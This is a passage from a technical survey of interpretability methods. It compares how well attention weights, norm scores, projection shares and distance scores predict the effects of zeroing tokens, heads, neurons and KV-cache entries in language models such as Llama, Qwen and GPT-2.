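Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested four scores on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B: the attention weight, the norm score, the norm score divided by the length of the block's output, and the absolute value of the projection share. For each head, they averaged a token's score over all later positions. They then set the projected value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer, so that each layer received the previous layer's altered output.

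On school math problems, the projection share did best for every model and removal rate. Removing the tokens with the highest shares raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) the most, and removing those with the lowest shares raised it the least. Attention weights did worst. Taking direction into account brought the largest improvement, while dividing by the output's length helped only a little. This division can't change the order of the tokens at any one position, because it divides all their scores by the same number. It only gives more weight in the average to positions where the block's output is short. Llama also kept its accuracy at higher removal rates on question-answering tasks when the projection share was used to select which tokens to drop.

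These tests remove many vectors at once, so a score that includes direction can do better than the norm score, even though setting a single weighted vector to zero moves the output by exactly its norm score. Suppose we remove 100 vectors of length 1, each with a component of 0.2 along the output and the rest in unrelated directions. The components along the output add up to 20, while the rest add up to a vector only about 10 units long, so the output changes by about 22. If the vectors had no component along the output, their norm scores would be the same, but the output would change by only about 10.

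The test ranked tokens by the absolute values of their shares, so shares of 0.1 and −0.1 counted as equally important. The result supports taking direction into account, but it doesn't show that the sign predicts whether a removal helps or hurts. Testing that would require removing tokens with large positive shares and tokens with large negative shares separately.

The comparison also left out distance scores. Cunningham and Muça Cirone criticize ALTI on theoretical grounds but don't test it, and Ferrando and colleagues had no projection share to compare with. There seems to be no published test that ranks the same summands by distance score and by projection share, then removes them in each order.

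### What happens when attention sinks may go

Cunningham and Muça Cirone didn't remove attention sinks in their main tests. They defined sinks as tokens whose cosine with the beginning-of-sequence token was above 0.95, and argued that removing them would unfairly penalize attention weights and norms. An appendix gives the results when sinks can be removed. When the highest-ranked tokens are removed first, ranking by attention removes the sinks and makes the models collapse at once, whereas ranking by projection share causes a more gradual decline.

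The paper treats the collapse as a failure of attention weights, but by the usual rule for comprehensiveness, a better ranking should do more damage, so attention weights would come out best on this version of the test. The paper protects sinks because they carry no meaning. That is reasonable if the goal is to find meaningful words, but then the test no longer measures which summands the model depends on most. Qwen3-8B also deteriorated early when the lowest-ranked tokens were removed first. It has several sinks, and most of the scoring methods gave them low scores. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that a token is safe to remove.

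The example head from the section on attention shows how this can happen. The first token gets 70% of the attention. Setting its value vector to zero barely shortens the head's output but turns it by about 60 degrees, so the output moves by 0.14, nearly its whole length. Hiding the token instead produces an output in the same new direction but with a length of 0.447, because the other tokens now get all of the attention. The distance score reflects only the small loss of length from zeroing the value vector, and nothing about the effect of hiding the token.

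In a separate experiment, Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vectors to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the vectors got shorter, which they take as evidence that the first token matters because it opposes the others. But shrinking a vector also shrinks its component perpendicular to the average of the others. In the example head, the first token's vector has a cosine of −0.45 with that average, so its perpendicular component is about twice as long as its opposing one. Removing only the opposing component would be a better test of their explanation.

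Chen and colleagues also left the beginning-of-sequence token out of their removals, but for the opposite reason, which is that they regard it as having no causal effect. They set input embeddings to zero, which may affect attention sinks very differently from setting value vectors to zero.

### A signed method and an unsigned one nearly tie

Chen and colleagues come closest to comparing distance scores with signed scores. They tested UNPACK, their signed method for tracing logit contributions back to the input, against Ferrando and Voita's unsigned Information Flow Routes, which they adapted to score input tokens. They ran the zeroing test from the previous section on GPT-2 Small with 300 sentences. The average gap between the two probability curves was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for Information Flow Routes, and −0.001 for a random ranking. Two other signed methods, which pass relevance backward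 through the network, scored 0.066 and 0.049.

In this test the sign made almost no difference, even though Information Flow Routes scores can't depend on the predicted word. On prompts with three different names, Information Flow Routes gave one of the names 7.2% of the total credit, both when the target was that name and when it was another. UNPACK gave the same name 23.9% when it was the target and 8.7% when another name was. The removal test doesn't detect this difference because it uses only the model's top prediction for each sentence. If the test had also measured a less likely word, Information Flow Routes would have had to use the same ranking for both words.

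We also can't tell from the near tie whether the distance formula is as good as a signed projection in general, because several features of UNPACK could help or hurt. It traces credit through the attention weights as well as the value vectors, limits its denominators as described earlier, and multiplies shares across layers.

The choice of output to explain mattered more than the choice between these two methods. When Chen and colleagues used one of the signed methods to explain GPT-2's raw logit for the target word, it passed the test on 6% of examples. It passed on 99% when they first subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, and the method had mostly explained this offset, which doesn't affect the softmax output.

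### Removing heads, layers and neurons

The length of a component's output can predict the effect of removing it well if we measure that length after applying the input weights of later blocks. Chen and colleagues multiplied each component's output by the input weights of every later feed-forward block and added up the lengths of the results. They then subtracted the component's output from the inputs of those blocks, leaving the attention blocks' inputs alone, and measured the rise in perplexity. Within layers, the rank correlation between the score and the rise in perplexity averaged 0.86 to 0.96 across five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

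For later attention blocks, they used the spread of a component's effect on the attention scores, since softmax ignores a shift that is the same for every token. The correlations were lower, at 0.72 to 0.86. These are still high, but the experiment used only five components per layer, chosen to cover the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get. It also didn't test the length of the output before multiplication by the reading weights as a score, so we don't know how much the multiplication improved the prediction.

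A cruder measure of length did less well in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), which studies models that combine attention with ways of mixing tokens that need less compute. The paper compares how much each layer changes the length of the stream with how much accuracy falls when that layer is removed. The correlation was 0.547 in a Qwen model and 0.265 in a Falcon model, so the change in length explains about 30% and 7% of the variance. One Qwen layer had a value more than three times the average, which could affect the Qwen correlation. A measure based on how much each layer changes the token probabilities didn't significantly predict the damage in either model.

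Logit contributions predict the effect of removing attention heads better than attention weights do in some models, but not all. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) looks for heads that retrieve information from a text without copying its exact words. It ranks heads by logit contribution and by attention weight, combining positions in the same way for both. Removing the top 50 heads from Qwen3-8B reduced its score on the retrieval task to 0.000 with the logit ranking and 0.148 with the attention ranking. Removing the heads chosen by the logit ranking also did more damage in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B. The two rankings did about equally well on two other models. The attention ranking was clearly better on Gemma-3-27B, where removing the top 20 heads left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the logit ranking. The paper concludes that ranking by logit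 contribution is more reliable across models, although removing the heads it selects does not always do more damage.

The clearest evidence for keeping the sign comes from Oskin. In the GPT-2-sized model described in the previous section, Oskin removed the top neurons and attention channels by signed contribution, by absolute contribution and by the size of their activations. For each set, Oskin divided the drop in the target token's logit by the average absolute change in all the other logits:

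| Ranking | Top 4 removed | Top 16 removed | Top 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Absolute contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Activation size | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The signed ranking had the most specific effect on the target at every size, partly because only drops in the target's logit improve the test score. An absolute ranking includes components that lower that logit, and removing them can raise it. The result still confirms that the sign of a logit contribution helps predict the effect of removing a component, which none of the token tests above could show.

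### Why removals don't add up

The size of the effect is much harder to predict than its direction. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 components, the target's logit fell by only 42%, 50% and 47%, respectively, of the sum of their contributions. The logit contributions are correct for the original run, but removing components changes the outputs of those that remain.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes the mechanism in its simplest form, with one head and the feed-forward block after it. Deleting the head's term from the sum leaves the block's term unchanged, but when the head is removed from the model, the block reads a stream without the head's output and computes a new vector. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, lists normalization, the softmax in attention and redundancy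 between components as further reasons why a component's contribution differs from the effect of removing it.

Normalization also affects how one should measure the damage, because a removal that lowers the final scale enlarges all the logits. Oskin therefore recommends using the gap between the target's logit and its strongest competitor's, which cancels any shift common to all logits. The raw logit and this gap typically changed in opposite directions in only 3% of cases in the main model, but in up to 45% in some models from other developers.

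The ranking can still be useful even if half of the predicted effect disappears. Oskin removed components in order of their contribution until the model's prediction changed, which typically took 13 components. Removing the same number at random rarely changed the prediction.

The ranking fails, though, to identify which components are enough to produce the prediction by themselves. Oskin kept a small set of components at the predicted position and set every other neuron and attention channel there to zero. A search found sets that still gave the right token, with a median size of eight components out of 46,080. But keeping the eight with the largest contributions worked for only 7% of predictions. A component with a large contribution often depends on inputs from others and no longer produces its usual output when those are zero, so the search had to add the components that supply them.

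These small sets aren't unique either. Oskin repeated the search from random starting points, and in a fifth of cases the new set shared no members with the original. If two sets can each produce the answer, removing one may have little effect, even though both contributed in the original run.

Chen and colleagues found a different mismatch on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Components in the first layer got high credit both on this task and on matched prompts without it. In layers 2 to 6, components that earlier experiments had shown to matter for the task appeared among the credited components 30 to 70 percentage points less often when the task was absent, while other components dropped by at most 19 points. Comparing scores on matched prompts can therefore help separate task-specific contributions from those that act like a constant, without removing anything.

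### Removal at scale: pruning the cache

Developers of language models also remove summands to save memory. While a model generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. For long texts, the cache can take more memory than the model itself. Many methods therefore delete the entries that seem least important, and the quality of the model's later answers shows how well the entries were chosen.

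Early methods kept the tokens with the most attention. *AhaKV* (2025) multiplies accumulated attention by the squared length of the value vector, which is close to a norm score. It first averages the squared lengths over neighboring tokens, because they vary so irregularly that using them directly would break up the text. *CriticalKV* (2025) tries to limit the worst-case change in the attention output. Adding it to three existing methods cut the loss from compression by more than half on average, over three models and 29 datasets. It uses Manhattan distance, but Euclidean distance gave similar gains, so the choice of metric seems to matter even less here than for ALTI.

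Zhang and colleagues score each token by the exact change in the head's output when only that token is removed, using the formula for hidden tokens given above. Finding the best group of tokens to delete is much harder, because the tokens' effects can reinforce or cancel each other. No efficient exact method is known, so Zhang and colleagues delete the tokens with the smallest individual effects.

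The change caused by this simple method is provably at most a certain factor larger than the smallest possible one, provided that the vectors $o-\tilde v_j$ of the candidate tokens all point into the same half of space, so that the effects of deleting several tokens can't cancel out completely. This condition held in 91%, 91% and 77% of the cases checked in three models on texts of 128,000 tokens. The guarantee is weak, with a factor of typically 10 to 12, but on groups small enough to try every combination, the change was typically at most 16% larger than the smallest possible one. On two standard benchmarks, with only 5% or 10% of the cache left, the method gave more accurate answers than the competing methods.

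A change in a head's output doesn't always affect the model's prediction. In *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate how much each deletion would change the next-token probabilities. They calculate the change in every attention block's output, add these changes to the final residual stream, convert the result to logits and compare the new probabilities with the old. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on tasks that require finding information in texts of 16,000 tokens, which was 75.0 with the full cache.

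| Compression setting | Attention weights | Change in attention output | Change in predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| 0.50 | 64.1 | 68.0 | 70.5 |
| 0.75 | 45.8 | 56.1 | 66.3 |
| 0.90 | 28.8 | 40.6 | 52.5 |

With light compression, the choice of score hardly matters, because almost any method can find a few unimportant tokens. With heavy compression, scores based on output change do much better than scores based on attention, and scores based on predicted probabilities do much better still. Some of this last gain may come from the selection procedure rather than the score, since Hwang and colleagues update their estimates as they add tokens to the group to be deleted. Their method also needs more computation during compression.

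Their estimate ignores how later layers would react, the same omission that made Oskin's predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This does less harm in pruning, because the method only has to rank the deletions roughly correctly. The sign of an effect doesn't matter, because the goal is to keep the probabilities as they were, and deleting a token that opposed the prediction changes them too.

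Unlike most removal tests, pruning the cache also has to happen before anyone knows how much attention the words the model hasn't written yet will give to each entry. Hwang and colleagues score each entry by its effect on predictions near the end of the text so far. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) first has the model write several short continuations, then scores each entry by its projected effect on those as well.
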